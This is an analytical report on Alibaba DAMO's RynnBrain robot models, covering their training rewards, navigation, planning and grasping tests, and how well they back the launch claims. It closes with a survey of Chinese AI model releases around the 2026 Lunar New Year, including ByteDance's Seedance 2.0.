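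The affordance reward depends on the distance between the predicted points and the correct ones. DAMO first rescales coordinates to lie between 0 and 1. It then averages the distances from each predicted point to the nearest correct point, does the same from each correct point to the nearest prediction, and takes the mean of the two averages, D. The reward is exp(−λD), which equals 1 for a perfect answer and falls towards 0 as D grows, with λ setting how fast. If the model answers (650, 575) and the correct point is (680, 615), the rescaled coordinates differ by 0.03 and 0.04, so D is 0.05. With λ at 10, a value chosen here only for illustration, the reward would be 0.61.

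When there are several correct points, measuring in both directions lowers the reward for a model that finds only one. The area reward has no such check, so a model could earn the full reward by giving one safe point in the middle of the rack, although a robot that has to put down several mugs would need more points.

For paths, the order of the points matters as well. DAMO spaces the points evenly along both the predicted and the correct path and then computes the discrete Fréchet distance between them. The usual picture is a person walking along one path and a dog along the other. Both may pause but neither may turn back, and the distance is the shortest leash that lets them both reach the end. The computation works forward point by point:

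c(i, j) = max(‖pᵢ − gⱼ‖, min(c(i−1, j), c(i, j−1), c(i−1, j−1)))

Here pᵢ and gⱼ are points on the predicted and correct paths, and c(i, j) is the leash length needed to reach them. The reward is again exp(−λD), but D is now the length of the leash. A path that runs through the right places in reverse scores badly because the two walkers start at opposite ends. A single large detour also greatly lowers the reward, even if the rest of the path is perfect, which makes sense when the detour could knock over a glass.

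The three formulas score only the final path, point or area, not the places the model marks while it reasons. The model can therefore get a full reward for a correct answer even if its earlier marks were imprecise. This may help explain the loose marks in the pillow and chopsticks examples.

GRPO also limits how much the model can change at each step. Let ρᵢ be the probability of answer i under the current model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. The model maximises the average over the five answers of

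min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 0.8, 1.28) × Aᵢ) − 0.02 × D_KL

The clip function keeps ρᵢ between the two limits. Making a good answer more likely brings no further gain once it is 1.28 times as likely as it was, and making a bad answer less likely brings no further gain once its probability has dropped to 0.8 of what it was. The last term penalizes the model more as its answers move further from those of a fixed reference model.

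If all five attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This often happens with very easy and very hard questions. DAMO used the model from the previous stage to score the candidate questions and kept those with scores between 40 and 80. It then added some where that model had chosen the wrong frame. The final set had 30,000 questions, and the model went through them ten times, for a total of 1.5 million attempts.

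### Navigation and planning

RynnBrain-Nav follows spoken-style directions such as "Go towards the black chair and turn left." After each new camera image, it chooses one of four moves: forward 30 centimetres, left 15 degrees, right 15 degrees, or stop. Turning a right-angled corner and walking three metres takes sixteen moves, plus one to stop. The model works from the images and its own earlier moves, without a map or depth sensor. The earlier images and moves stay in the input as alternating turns in a long conversation.

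DAMO trained it in Habitat, a simulator of real buildings, on 450,000 clips of correct routes through 60 environments and 300,000 samples from another dataset. A model trained only on correct routes doesn't learn what to do after a wrong turn, so DAMO ran the trained model in the simulator, added the routes it took to the data, and trained it again. The team repeated this process, called DAgger, several times.

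RynnBrain-Plan chooses the next step for a robot's arms. Its output must be one complete sentence that includes the boxes and points.

A single image often does not show how much of a task is done. If a robot has been told to share out cutlery among three people, an image of two forks on the table does not show whether the robot put them there. Plan therefore keeps the whole exchange in its input, including every earlier image and every step it has given. Dang and colleagues call this history an "explicit memory buffer". The model uses it to decide what to do next, but the locations it gives always refer to the latest frame of the current turn.

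The foundation model could already plan single steps, so this last stage took very little data. DAMO recorded 100 demonstrations each of sorting food, tidying a desk and laying a table. A small company with its own robot could record that many, which makes Plan a practical starting point for others. Because the demonstrations cover only three tasks, the model's ability to handle anything else has to come mostly from the earlier training.

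### From noise to movement

RynnBrain-VLA moves the arm to carry out a step from Plan. Its input includes the instruction with the coordinates as text, the frame those coordinates refer to, current images from three cameras and the state of the robot. Plan outputs locations in the same format that the VLA takes as input, so no conversion is needed. But the coordinates refer to a frame from the start of the step. If someone moves a mug while the arm is reaching for it, the VLA has to recognise the same mug in the current images.

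The VLA generates an action chunk by flow matching instead of choosing the numbers one at a time the way a language model chooses words. It starts from random numbers and shifts them in several small steps until they form a sensible movement. Training mixes a movement from a real demonstration with random noise, and the model learns from the mixture which direction leads from the noise to the real movement.

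Suppose one number in the chunk records that the demonstration moves the hand 4 centimetres to the right, and the random number is −2. An equal mixture of the two is 1. The model receives the 1 and a signal that it is halfway, and learns to output +6, the difference between −2 and 4. Training repeats this with different noise and different mixtures. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration, so the model draws random numbers, predicts the direction, moves them a fraction of the way and predicts again.

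Flow matching helps because there is often more than one good movement. For example, a robot's hand can approach a mug from the left or the right. A model trained to give one best guess may output the average of the two, which would drive the hand into the mug. With flow matching, the model can produce either approach, depending on its random starting point.

DAMO had RynnBrain-2B generate movements itself instead of attaching a separate network. Three small additions convert the noisy movements, the progress signal and the final movements to and from the size of the model's internal features. The movement numbers come last in the input, so the model can save time by processing the images and text once and reusing the result at every small step.

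RynnBrain had much less training data for movement than for its other skills. People steered a Franka arm by remote control through six pick-and-place tasks with three objects. The VLA is therefore a test of whether RynnBrain's ability to identify locations carries over to movement, rather than a finished controller for household robots.

### What "spatiotemporal memory" means here

RynnBrain's memory consists of the frames and text in its current input, and the model loses access to them once they leave the input. Much of the launch coverage repeated the claim that RynnBrain gives robots "spatiotemporal memory" for the first time. *Alibaba (阿里巴巴) DAMO Academy Releases RynnBrain Embodied AI Model* (Zhang, 2026) gives the usual example of a robot that has to stop in the middle of task A for task B, then remembers where and when it left off and carries on. RynnBrain has no store for saving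 what the robot has seen, though this example suggests one.

The example can still work if the frames from task A are in the input, because the model can use them. Plan's dialogue history also lists the steps Plan has already given. DAMO found that a version of Plan trained without this history did far worse on long tasks. How long the memory lasts therefore depends on how much the input can hold.

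In DAMO's tests, the software took two frames per second and at most 512 frames, enough for 4 minutes and 16 seconds. It spaced the frames further apart for longer videos, so an hour of work would leave one frame every seven seconds. The frames also shared a fixed budget of pixels, so each frame of a long video had less detail than one from a short video. With all 512 in use, each would be only about 296 by 166 pixels, and a mug 60 pixels wide in the camera's original 1,280-pixel image would shrink to 14. The CoP and Nav models trained with up to 2,048 frames, or 17 minutes, but the whole input had to fit into 16,384 tokens, an average of at most eight per frame when all 2,048 were used.

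The claim to be first is also hard to accept, because Qwen3-VL could already process long videos and RynnEC answered questions about objects in video tours of homes. DAMO added training in searching the input for a place and reporting it with a frame number. For example, when asked where to put a mug, RynnBrain can point to a drying rack in frame 3 even if the camera has since turned away.

The point marks where the rack appeared in an earlier image, but doesn't give its location relative to the robot's current position. To reach the rack, the robot also has to know where its camera was at frame 3 and how far the rack was from it, and a two-dimensional point contains neither. RynnBrain can answer some questions about distance and direction in words, but a robot returning to the rack would need a map or another system that tracks its position. Version 1.1 later added 3D boxes, but only for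 objects in a single image.

Dang and colleagues are more modest about this than the coverage was. In their conclusion, they describe future robots as a set of components in which RynnBrain would be the brain, with "memory modules" listed separately.

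## What RynnBrain's tests showed

When DAMO launched RynnBrain, it claimed record scores on 16 benchmarks for robot models. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported on 10 February that the models had beaten two leading rivals, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2. Caixin Global repeated the comparison with Google's model, and Techzine's *Alibaba launches open source AI model RynnBrain for robotics* mentions both rivals. Alibaba's English statement, Liu's *Alibaba Unveiled Open-Sourced Embodied Foundation Model for Robotics*, was more cautious, calling RynnBrain's performance "competitive with" the same two models. None of these accounts lists the 16 benchmarks.

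A week later, Dang and colleagues published scores on 28 benchmarks. Twenty test embodied skills, and eight test general understanding of images and video. Six of the embodied tests come from RynnBrain-Bench, which the team made.

The number of records RynnBrain holds depends on which models it is compared with. Against five other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RynnBrain-8B had the best score on 17 of the 20 embodied tests and tied for first on another. When the comparison includes larger models and the general models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the best RynnBrain of any size leads on ten tests, four of them DAMO's own, ties on one and trails on nine. A claim of 16 records is therefore plausible only if it leaves out the strongest general models.

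### What the benchmarks ask

VSI-Bench tests how well a model can answer questions about the layout of rooms from a video of a walk through them. Some questions are multiple choice and others need a number. Typical questions are how many bins are in the room, how far the door is from the telephone, and whether the telephone is to the front left of someone standing by the window and facing the keyboard.

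MMSI-Bench and MindCube use still images. MMSI-Bench questions require combining several images, for example to work out which way the camera moved between two photographs. In MindCube, the model gets a few views of a scene and must work out what is where from another viewpoint, including objects hidden in some of the views.

ERQA, which Google introduced in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), is a set of 400 multiple-choice questions on topics such as actions, paths and the state of a task. According to *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), it focuses more than object-recognition tests do on whether an answer would help a robot make decisions, such as which action to take.

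In RefSpatial-Bench, the model must point to an object or an empty place from a description of its position relative to other things. The score is the share of points that land in the correct region. RoboSpatial uses single photographs of homes. In part of it, the model must point to free space. In the rest, it answers yes-or-no questions about how objects are arranged and whether an object would fit in a given spot.

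| Test | RynnBrain-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 71.0 | 60.3 | 53.7 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| MMSI-Bench | 39.6 | 29.6 | 31.3 | – | 49.2 |
| MindCube | 56.6 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 54.7 | 70.8 |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 54.8 | 70.5 |
| RoboSpatial | 73.1 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 56.0 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 53.4 | 33.1 | 48.5 | 65.5 |

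The scores for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 come from the RynnBrain 1.1 report by Li and colleagues, and the others from the February report.

### Where the training helped

RynnBrain-8B scored 71.0 on VSI-Bench, far above Gemini 3 Pro. Model size made little difference, since RynnBrain-2B scored 70.5. Most of the lead probably comes from the training data, which included VSI-590K, a large collection of the same kind of question. Six more of the 14 outside tests share a source with one of RynnBrain's training sets: RefSpatial-Bench, two tests from a dataset called ShareRobot, and three sets of questions about first-person or robot video (EgoTaskQA, QAEgo4D and Open-X VQA).

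This is common practice, and such datasets normally keep separate parts for training and testing, so it doesn't mean that RynnBrain was trained on the test questions. But RynnBrain was trained on these types of question, and many of the models it was compared with probably were not. A high score on them is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar question.

ERQA, MMSI-Bench, RoboSpatial and MindCube are better evidence, because Dang and colleagues list no matching training set for any of them. RynnBrain-8B beat its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, by 10.0 points on MMSI-Bench, 14.9 on RoboSpatial and 20.6 on MindCube. These gains are large, so the training seems to have improved the model's spatial reasoning in general.

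On ERQA the gain was only 2.0 points, or eight questions out of 400. RynnBrain-8B led Cosmos-Reason2 by 0.8 points, or three questions, and tied with another embodied model, MiMo-Embodied-7B. A lead of three questions could easily come from the test settings. DAMO normally had the model choose the most probable token each time, but allowed some randomness on ERQA and a few other tests because this raised the scores. Dang and colleagues do not report whether DAMO did the same for the rival models.

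Memory was the main feature promoted at the launch, but RynnBrain showed no gain on one relevant test. QAEgo4D asks about earlier events in a long first-person video, such as where the camera wearer left something. RynnBrain-8B scored 43.9 and its base model 44.0, while the two 30B models tied at 47.3. QAEgo4D was also one of the tests with a matching training set.

RynnBrain was worse than its base models at reading text in first-person video, even though DAMO had added about a million training samples for that skill. On the indoor part of EgoTextVQA, the 8B model scored 31.6 against 38.9 for its base, and the 30B model scored 34.6 against 41.3. One possible cause is the style of the answers. DAMO prompted the models for as much detail as possible on this test, while the reading examples in DAMO's report have answers of one to three words.

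RynnBrain showed no such drop overall on the eight general tests. RynnBrain-8B improved slightly on three, did worse on four and tied on one. Its largest losses were 4.2 points on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs, and 3.1 on ChartQA, which asks about charts. The 30B model also lost 4.0 on RealWorldQA but gained 4.6 on ChartQA. These changes are small compared with the loss of general ability in π0.5, so DAMO's training largely preserved what Qwen3-VL could do.

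### Who ran the rival models

Developers rarely publish scores on all the tests another team wants to use, so DAMO ran many of the rival models itself. In the comparison of small models, DAMO produced 44 of the 70 rival scores on outside tests, including all 14 for Cosmos-Reason2.

Such runs are sensitive to details like the prompt's wording, the image resolution and the number of video frames. *PhysBrain 1.5*, a report on another robot model, describes one way to make them fairer. Its developers gave all the models the same image resolution and number of frames, and used each rival's official prompt where there was one, its recommended thinking settings and its own format for points. Dang and colleagues publish prompts for each benchmark but no separate versions for different models.

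Some of DAMO's scores suggest that these details mattered. On the object questions in RynnBrain-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.6 in the February report and 58.4 in the July report by Li and colleagues. On MindCube, a multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 10.4 in the July report, while the older GPT-5.2 scored 61.7 in the February report. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at spatial reasoning. More probably, the scoring software could not read many of its answers.

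The two grasping tests, Cornell-Grasp and VMRD-Grasp, have a similar problem. Both require a grasp rectangle, a format that RynnBrain was trained on with about a million samples. RoboBrain 2.0 and Pelican-VL, two other embodied models, scored between 0.0 and 0.7, probably because they had never learned the format. RynnBrain-8B scored only 26.6 and 14.1. Li and colleagues later dropped the rectangle, partly because an object can have many good grasps and a test with one reference rectangle may mark the others wrong.

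### RynnBrain-Bench

DAMO made its own benchmark, RynnBrain-Bench, because existing ones mostly ask about single images or refer to objects only by name. It has 12,000 questions about 3,616 video clips of homes. Many questions refer to an object by a frame number and a box, and many answers must include a frame number too.

Two of RynnBrain's six tests ask for answers in words or numbers. RynnBrain-Object covers nine properties, such as colour, material and function, as well as counting. RynnBrain-Spatial covers sizes, distances and directions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the answers given in words, either as right or wrong or in steps of 0.2.

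In RynnBrain-Grounding, the model must choose a frame in which an object is visible and draw a box around the object. The box's intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box must exceed 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the correct box around the mug runs from (540, 470) to (665, 690). A box of the same size that is 40 units too far to the right has an IoU of 85/165, or 0.52, and passes. At 45 units, the IoU is 80/170, or 0.47, and the answer scores zero.

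The last three tests require the model to give an area, an affordance or a path, again with a frame number. Choosing a frame without the target scores zero. Affordance scoring is very lenient about distance. With coordinates rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an answer in a valid frame scores exp(−d), where d is the distance to the nearest correct point. A point that misses by a tenth of the image's width still scores 0.90, and one that misses by a quarter scores 0.78. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, a tenth is 128 pixels, about twice the width of a 60-pixel mug. RynnBrain-8B's score of 90.4 therefore overstates its precision, and this leniency helps explain why most rivals scored above 70.

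DAMO's models have a clear advantage on this benchmark because its clips and questions come from the same kind of home video, and largely from the same process, as some of RynnBrain's training data. The test homes were absent from training for the earlier RynnEC, but Dang and colleagues do not state whether this was also true for RynnBrain. RynnBrain-8B beat the best rival of similar size by 29.4 points on objects, 24.9 on spatial questions and 18.8 on grounding. Format explains part of these leads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and RoboBrain 2.0-32B both scored 0.0 on grounding, although RoboBrain got 76.1 on affordances. On paths, where the same advantage should apply, RynnBrain-8B led Cosmos-Reason2 by only half a point.

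DAMO also used the area, affordance and path tests to measure RynnBrain-CoP, the version that marks places as it reasons.

| Model | Affordance | Area | Path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | 90.3 | 59.6 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| RynnBrain-8B | 90.4 | 56.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, in the CoP comparison | 83.9 | 50.7 | 60.6 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, in the main comparison | 86.0 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |

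The extra training raised the path score by 6.7 points and the area score by 3.4, and left the affordance score unchanged. Dang and colleagues describe CoP as far ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, based on a lead of 8.7 points. Their report also contains a higher set of Gemini scores, which reduces the lead to 0.6 points and puts Gemini ahead on areas and paths. The CoP comparison ran every model in thinking mode, which may explain the difference. If so, Gemini scored higher without thinking mode, and those scores are the fairer comparison.

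### The claim against Google and NVIDIA

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a version of Gemini that Google adapted for robots. Like RynnBrain, it interprets scenes, points to things and plans, and leaves the movements to a VLA. The launch claim included it among the models RynnBrain had beaten, but the main tables and appendices of the February report contain no scores for it. Li and colleagues included scores for it in July but marked none as their own runs, so they presumably took the numbers from published results.

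Those scores cover five of the 20 embodied tests in the February report. RynnBrain-8B is ahead on four of the five, by 25.2 points on VSI-Bench, 10.7 on RefSpatial-Bench, 10.5 on RoboSpatial and 1.9 on MindCube. It is also ahead by 2.0 on EmbSpatial, a test of spatial relations that DAMO added later. On ERQA it is behind by 8.0 points, or 32 questions, which is too many to attribute to chance. The larger RynnBrain-30B-A3B also trails on ERQA, scoring 46.3. The smallest model, RynnBrain-2B, trails on MindCube as well, scoring 50.1 against 54.7.

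RynnBrain-8B's advantage on RoboSpatial came from pointing to free space. On the yes-or-no questions, it scored 80.0, Google's model 79.3 and Cosmos-Reason2 76.3, so they were about equally good at judging a scene. When the task was to point to free space, RynnBrain scored 60.1, Google's model 31.1 and Cosmos-Reason2 24.6. Robots need this skill to put things down, and DAMO had trained RynnBrain on more than three million samples of this kind.

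The ERQA comparison may not be like for like. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scores higher across 15 benchmarks, including ERQA, when it is allowed to write more reasoning before it answers. The benefit was larger for questions about images and video than for pointing. In its ERQA prompt, DAMO asks for the letter of the answer straight away. Some of Google's lead could therefore come from extra thinking time, which a robot does not always have. Li and colleagues do not report how much reasoning produced the Google scores.

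The available evidence supports part of the claim that RynnBrain surpassed Google's model. RynnBrain-8B did better than Google's model at pointing and on questions about the layout of rooms, but worse on the test closest to a robot's decisions. Neither report gives a score for Google's model on the other 15 tests. Liu's phrase "competitive with" fits this evidence better than the claim does.

The claim that RynnBrain outperforms NVIDIA's models has more support. RynnBrain-8B scored higher than Cosmos-Reason2-8B on 19 of the 20 tests, all but QAEgo4D, where it scored 43.9 to NVIDIA's 46.9. Four of the wins were too narrow to mean much, including ERQA and both path tests, but it led by 12 to 27 points on VSI-Bench, RoboSpatial, MindCube and RefSpatial-Bench. Li and colleagues also tested a 32B version of Cosmos-Reason2, which scored 67.0 on VSI-Bench and 45.5 on RefSpatial-Bench, still below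 RynnBrain-8B. The main reservation is that DAMO ran NVIDIA's models itself.

These tests also support DAMO's claim that a model with 3 billion active parameters could beat a 72B model. RynnBrain-30B-A3B beat Pelican-VL-72B on 19 of the 20. Pelican was better at reading text in first-person video and on half of the general tests.

### Finding the way

Such benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions. Dang and colleagues also tested three of the specialised models on tasks closer to a robot's work.

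RynnBrain-Nav was tested in simulated buildings it had not trained on, where it had to follow written directions from two collections, R2R and RxR. RxR's directions are longer and more detailed. On R2R, the model stopped at the goal in 58.6% of runs, but at some point came close enough to count as reaching it in 71.6%. So in 13% of runs, it reached the goal but failed to stop there.

The closest rival, StreamVLN, also uses only an ordinary camera. It succeeded in 56.9% of R2R runs and 52.9% of RxR runs, compared with RynnBrain-Nav's 56.1% on RxR. StreamVLN took more direct routes on R2R. The usual measure of this, SPL, scores each successful run as the shortest distance to the goal divided by the distance the robot covered, and failed runs score zero. If the goal is 10 metres away and the robot walks 12.5 metres to reach it, the run scores 0.8. StreamVLN's SPL was 51.9 and RynnBrain-Nav's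 was 49.6. StreamVLN also kept closer to the described route on RxR.

DAMO trained RynnBrain and the original Qwen3-VL on the same navigation data to find out how much RynnBrain's earlier training contributed. RynnBrain did better at every size, with a success rate 7.2 points higher at 2B. This is some of the best evidence in the report because only the starting model differed. However, the 30B-A3B model did no better than the 8B models. Dang and colleagues suggest that a mixture-of-experts model like this one may not suit navigation, or may need a different kind of training.

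Training the model on its own routes helped about as much. The 8B model's success rate was 50.6% before this training, 56.4% after one round and 58.5% after two, and a third round added little. The team also ran the model in a real building but published only examples, without a success rate.

### Planning with a person as the arm

When a robot fails at a long task, it can be hard to tell whether the plan or the movement caused the failure. To rule out robot movement errors, DAMO had a person carry out each step that RynnBrain-Plan gave, using a hand-held gripper. Trained assessors recorded the share of sub-tasks completed by the end. The team ran each model five times on each task and averaged the results.

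RynnBrain-Plan was tested on four tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Its training had included three of them: sorting food, laying a table and tidying a desk. The fourth, clearing a table, was new. In the hard version of sorting food, the model had to arrange fruit in rows on either side of a mug without moving the fruit in a bowl. In the hard version of laying the table, it had to set places for four people, with every cup on the right.

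DAMO compared RynnBrain-Plan with Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B. On the hard version of tidying the desk, RynnBrain-Plan-30B-A3B completed 75% of the sub-tasks, while the other two models completed almost none. On the hard version of clearing the table, RynnBrain-Plan completed all the sub-tasks, Gemini about 60% and Qwen3-VL under 10%. Gemini did better on the medium version of laying the table.

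The comparison favours RynnBrain-Plan on three of the tasks, because it had been trained on them and Dang and colleagues mention no such training for the other models. Training Qwen3-VL on the same 300 demonstrations would have been a fairer test. Clearing the table is the most convincing result, though it also involves pens, cups, forks and a pen holder, which are similar to the objects in the training tasks. DAMO's launch claim that a few hundred samples were enough to beat Gemini 3 Pro at planning is therefore true of these tasks, but may not extend to very different ones.

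The team also trained a version on single steps, without the dialogue history of earlier images and instructions. The table gives the share of sub-tasks that the 30B-A3B model completed at the easy, medium and hard levels.

| Task | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 85 / 91 / 62 | 75 / 30 / 0 |
| Tidying a desk | 84 / 92 / 75 | 58 / 10 / 0 |
| Laying a table | 95 / 62 / 75 | 28 / 0 / 0 |
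| Clearing a table | 100 / 90 / 100 | 95 / 0 / 0 |

Averaged over all 12 conditions, progress was 84% with the history and 25% without it. The 8B model's progress fell from 75% to 23%. Each condition had only five runs, and the scores were noisy. For example, the 8B model scored 55% on the hard desk but 41% on the medium one. Still, an effect this large and consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

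Using a person as the arm also makes the test easier, because someone told to pick up a fork at a certain point will still pick it up if the point is slightly off, whereas a robot might close its gripper on the table. The experiment measures whether the steps and their order are right, but provides little evidence of how precise the coordinates are.

### Thirty grasps

The grasping experiment used a real Franka arm. Several similar objects lay on a table, and the instruction gave the coordinates of the one to pick up. Two of the three set-ups had four objects, mostly bread in one and mostly bowls in the other, and the third had a mixture of six. DAMO ran ten trials of each set-up per model, rearranging the objects and the target each time. It compared RynnBrain-VLA with a Qwen3-VL model that had the same design and training data, and with π0.5, which it also trained further and gave the same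 form of instruction.

| Model | Touched the right object first | Picked up any object | Picked up the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-VLA | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Qwen3-VL version | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| π0.5 | 17 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 14 of 30 (47%) |

With only 30 trials per model, the measured success rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 59% to 88% for RynnBrain-VLA, 42% to 75% for the Qwen3-VL version, and 30% to 64% for π0.5. If RynnBrain-VLA and the Qwen3-VL version were equally good, a gap of five or more successes would turn up in about 27% of such experiments (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The same test gives about 3% for the gap between RynnBrain-VLA and π0.5. DAMO would have needed about 120 trials per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 77% and 60%.

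The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that RynnBrain-VLA beats π0.5 at this task, but only a hint that RynnBrain's training gave it an edge over plain Qwen3-VL. Dang and colleagues credit that edge to better localisation from practice in pointing. But the Qwen3-VL version touched the right object first in every trial, and its 12 failures came afterwards, when it had to grasp the object. RynnBrain's training on handles and grasps might help with that, but the difference between 24 pick-ups and 18 is again too small to be sure.

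π0.5 reached for the wrong object in 13 of 30 trials, while the two models built on Qwen3-VL made one such mistake between them. That gap is too wide to be due to chance, and it fits the idea that a VLA follows precise instructions better if its base model can already work with coordinates, as Qwen3-VL could before DAMO trained it further.

DAMO also ran the planner and the VLA together on the arm, but published only image sequences, without a success rate. Google had measured the success rate of its own system. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the failure rate on long tasks fell from 44.5% to 22% when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 replaced a general Gemini model as the planner and the VLA stayed the same. The drop came mostly from fewer planning mistakes.

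## The other Chinese AI releases of February 2026

RynnBrain was one of at least three AI models that Chinese companies announced on 10 February 2026, and more followed almost every day that week. The Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, and the public holiday began on the 15th. Chinese technology companies treat the holiday as a launch deadline, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026). Staff are about to leave for the break, and a model released just before it can hold the attention of people at home on their phones.

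### The holiday and the memory of DeepSeek

This audience matters most to companies with an app. Asia Society's *China 5* describes the holiday as the best time of year to become people's default AI assistant, because hundreds of millions of them spend long hours on their phones chatting, paying and trying things out. By ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba committed 3 billion yuan (about $400 million) to promoting its Qwen app, Tencent 1 billion to its assistant Yuanbao, and the search company Baidu 500 million to its own assistant. Alibaba spent its money on coupons for people who shopped through the chatbot, and counted more than 120 million orders in six days. China's market regulator responded by warning about promotions that distort competition.

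ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, led in users, with 155 million a week in December 2025 against 20.8 million for Yuanbao. On 14 February, Alibaba's assistant and one from its affiliate Ant Group took the top two places on Apple's chart of free apps in China, and Doubao came third, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026). Coupons can quickly raise an app's download ranking, though, and Doubao kept its lead in actual use. Fortune (2026) put its daily users over the holiday at 100 million.

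The other reason for the rush was DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that was little known until January 2025, when it released a cheap, open model that came close to the best American ones. Its app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value in one day. *A year on from DeepSeek shock, get set for flurry* (Baptista, 2026) describes how this changed Chinese companies' views on openness. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had argued that closed models would dominate, but within days of DeepSeek's success, Baidu and other large companies began to open parts of their own models.

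Fortune (2025) reported that a series of Chinese companies, not just DeepSeek, had updated their models in the weeks before the 2025 Lunar New Year. In 2026, unlike the year before, rivals expected a major DeepSeek release, this time a model called V4, and they hurried to release their own models first so that they would not be caught off guard again. V4 did not arrive before the holiday, and as of 18 February DeepSeek had not officially released anything.

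### The main releases

| Date | Model | Developer | What it does | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Kling 3.0 | Kuaishou, a short-video company | Generates video, with storyboards and several characters | Closed |
| 7 February, officially 12 February | Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | Generates video and sound together | Closed |
| 10 February | RynnBrain | Alibaba's DAMO Academy | Locates things and plans a robot's next steps | Open |
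| 10 February | DM0 | Dexmal, a robotics start-up | Robot model trained on data from several kinds of robot | Not stated |
| 11 February | GLM-5 | Zhipu, a Beijing start-up | Writes code and works through long tasks | Open |
| 11 February | M2.5 | MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up | Writes code and does general office work | Open |
| 14 February | Doubao 2.0 | ByteDance | Carries out tasks with many steps; includes a coding model | Closed |

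Most of these dates come from the Reuters list that Baptista compiled on 14 February. ChinaTalk dates GLM-5 and M2.5 one day later and Doubao 2.0 one day earlier. The Reuters dates are probably right, because Reuters reported GLM-5's release the day after it happened and Caixin also dates Doubao 2.0 to the 14th. Baptista labels GLM-5 and M2.5 as open source but doesn't label DM0 that way.

Among the smaller launches, Tencent released a compressed language model for phones on 10 February. The next day iFlytek, which specialises in speech technology, released Spark X2, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and a trillion-parameter model from Ant Group came out on the 16th, Lunar New Year's Eve.

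Three models in the table are closed, including both that generate video. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies broadly agree on openness for language models but not for video, where Kuaishou, ByteDance and MiniMax all keep their best models closed. Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, blurred this distinction when it wrote that "Chinese companies are actively embracing open source" in an editorial praising Seedance 2.0, which nobody outside ByteDance can download.

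### How Seedance 2.0 makes a clip

Sources give three different launch dates for Seedance 2.0. Asia Society gives Saturday 7 February. Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026) gives Monday the 9th, when well-known users published their reviews. ByteDance officially announced the model on Thursday the 12th. The dates are consistent if some users had access from the weekend and ByteDance waited until Thursday to announce it. The model's name on ByteDance's cloud service ends in 260128, which looks like a date, so this version may have been ready by 28 January.

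A user can give the model text, up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips at once, and use the text to explain what each file is for. In one example from ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), the user provides four images, showing a storyboard, the character, the setting and the props, and asks the model to turn them into a 15-second film. A video clip can supply a movement or a camera angle to copy, and an audio clip can supply a rhythm or a voice. The model can also edit an existing video, for example by replacing one character, or add footage before or after it.

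The output lasts between 4 and 15 seconds, at 480p or 720p, with stereo sound. It can contain several shots. The model generates the whole sequence in one pass, which helps a character keep the same face and clothes from one shot to the next.

Seedance 2.0 also generates picture and sound jointly in a single model, so it can produce the clash of two swords and the sound of it together. Seedance 1.5 generated the two streams side by side and kept them synchronized. A system that adds sound to a finished silent video has to work out from the frames when the swords touched and how hard.

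ByteDance has said little about how the model does this. It describes the architecture as unified and "sparse", which usually means a mixture of experts. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points out that the company has not disclosed the design, parameter count, training data or training method. DAMO published far more about RynnBrain in its technical report, including the reward formulas.

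### What ByteDance measured

ByteDance tested Seedance 2.0 on its own benchmark, with experts from advertising and game production among the judges. They scored clips from 1 to 5. The technical report, ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026), compares the results with Kling 3.0, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1. These are the scores for clips made from text alone:

| | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 |
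|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.73 |
| Following the prompt (picture) | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Visual style | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| Match of sound and picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.65 | 2.54 |

The judges gave 98% of Seedance's clips at least a 3 for motion, which ByteDance counts as usable, but only 10% got a 5. About one clip in seven scored below 3 on how well it followed the prompt.

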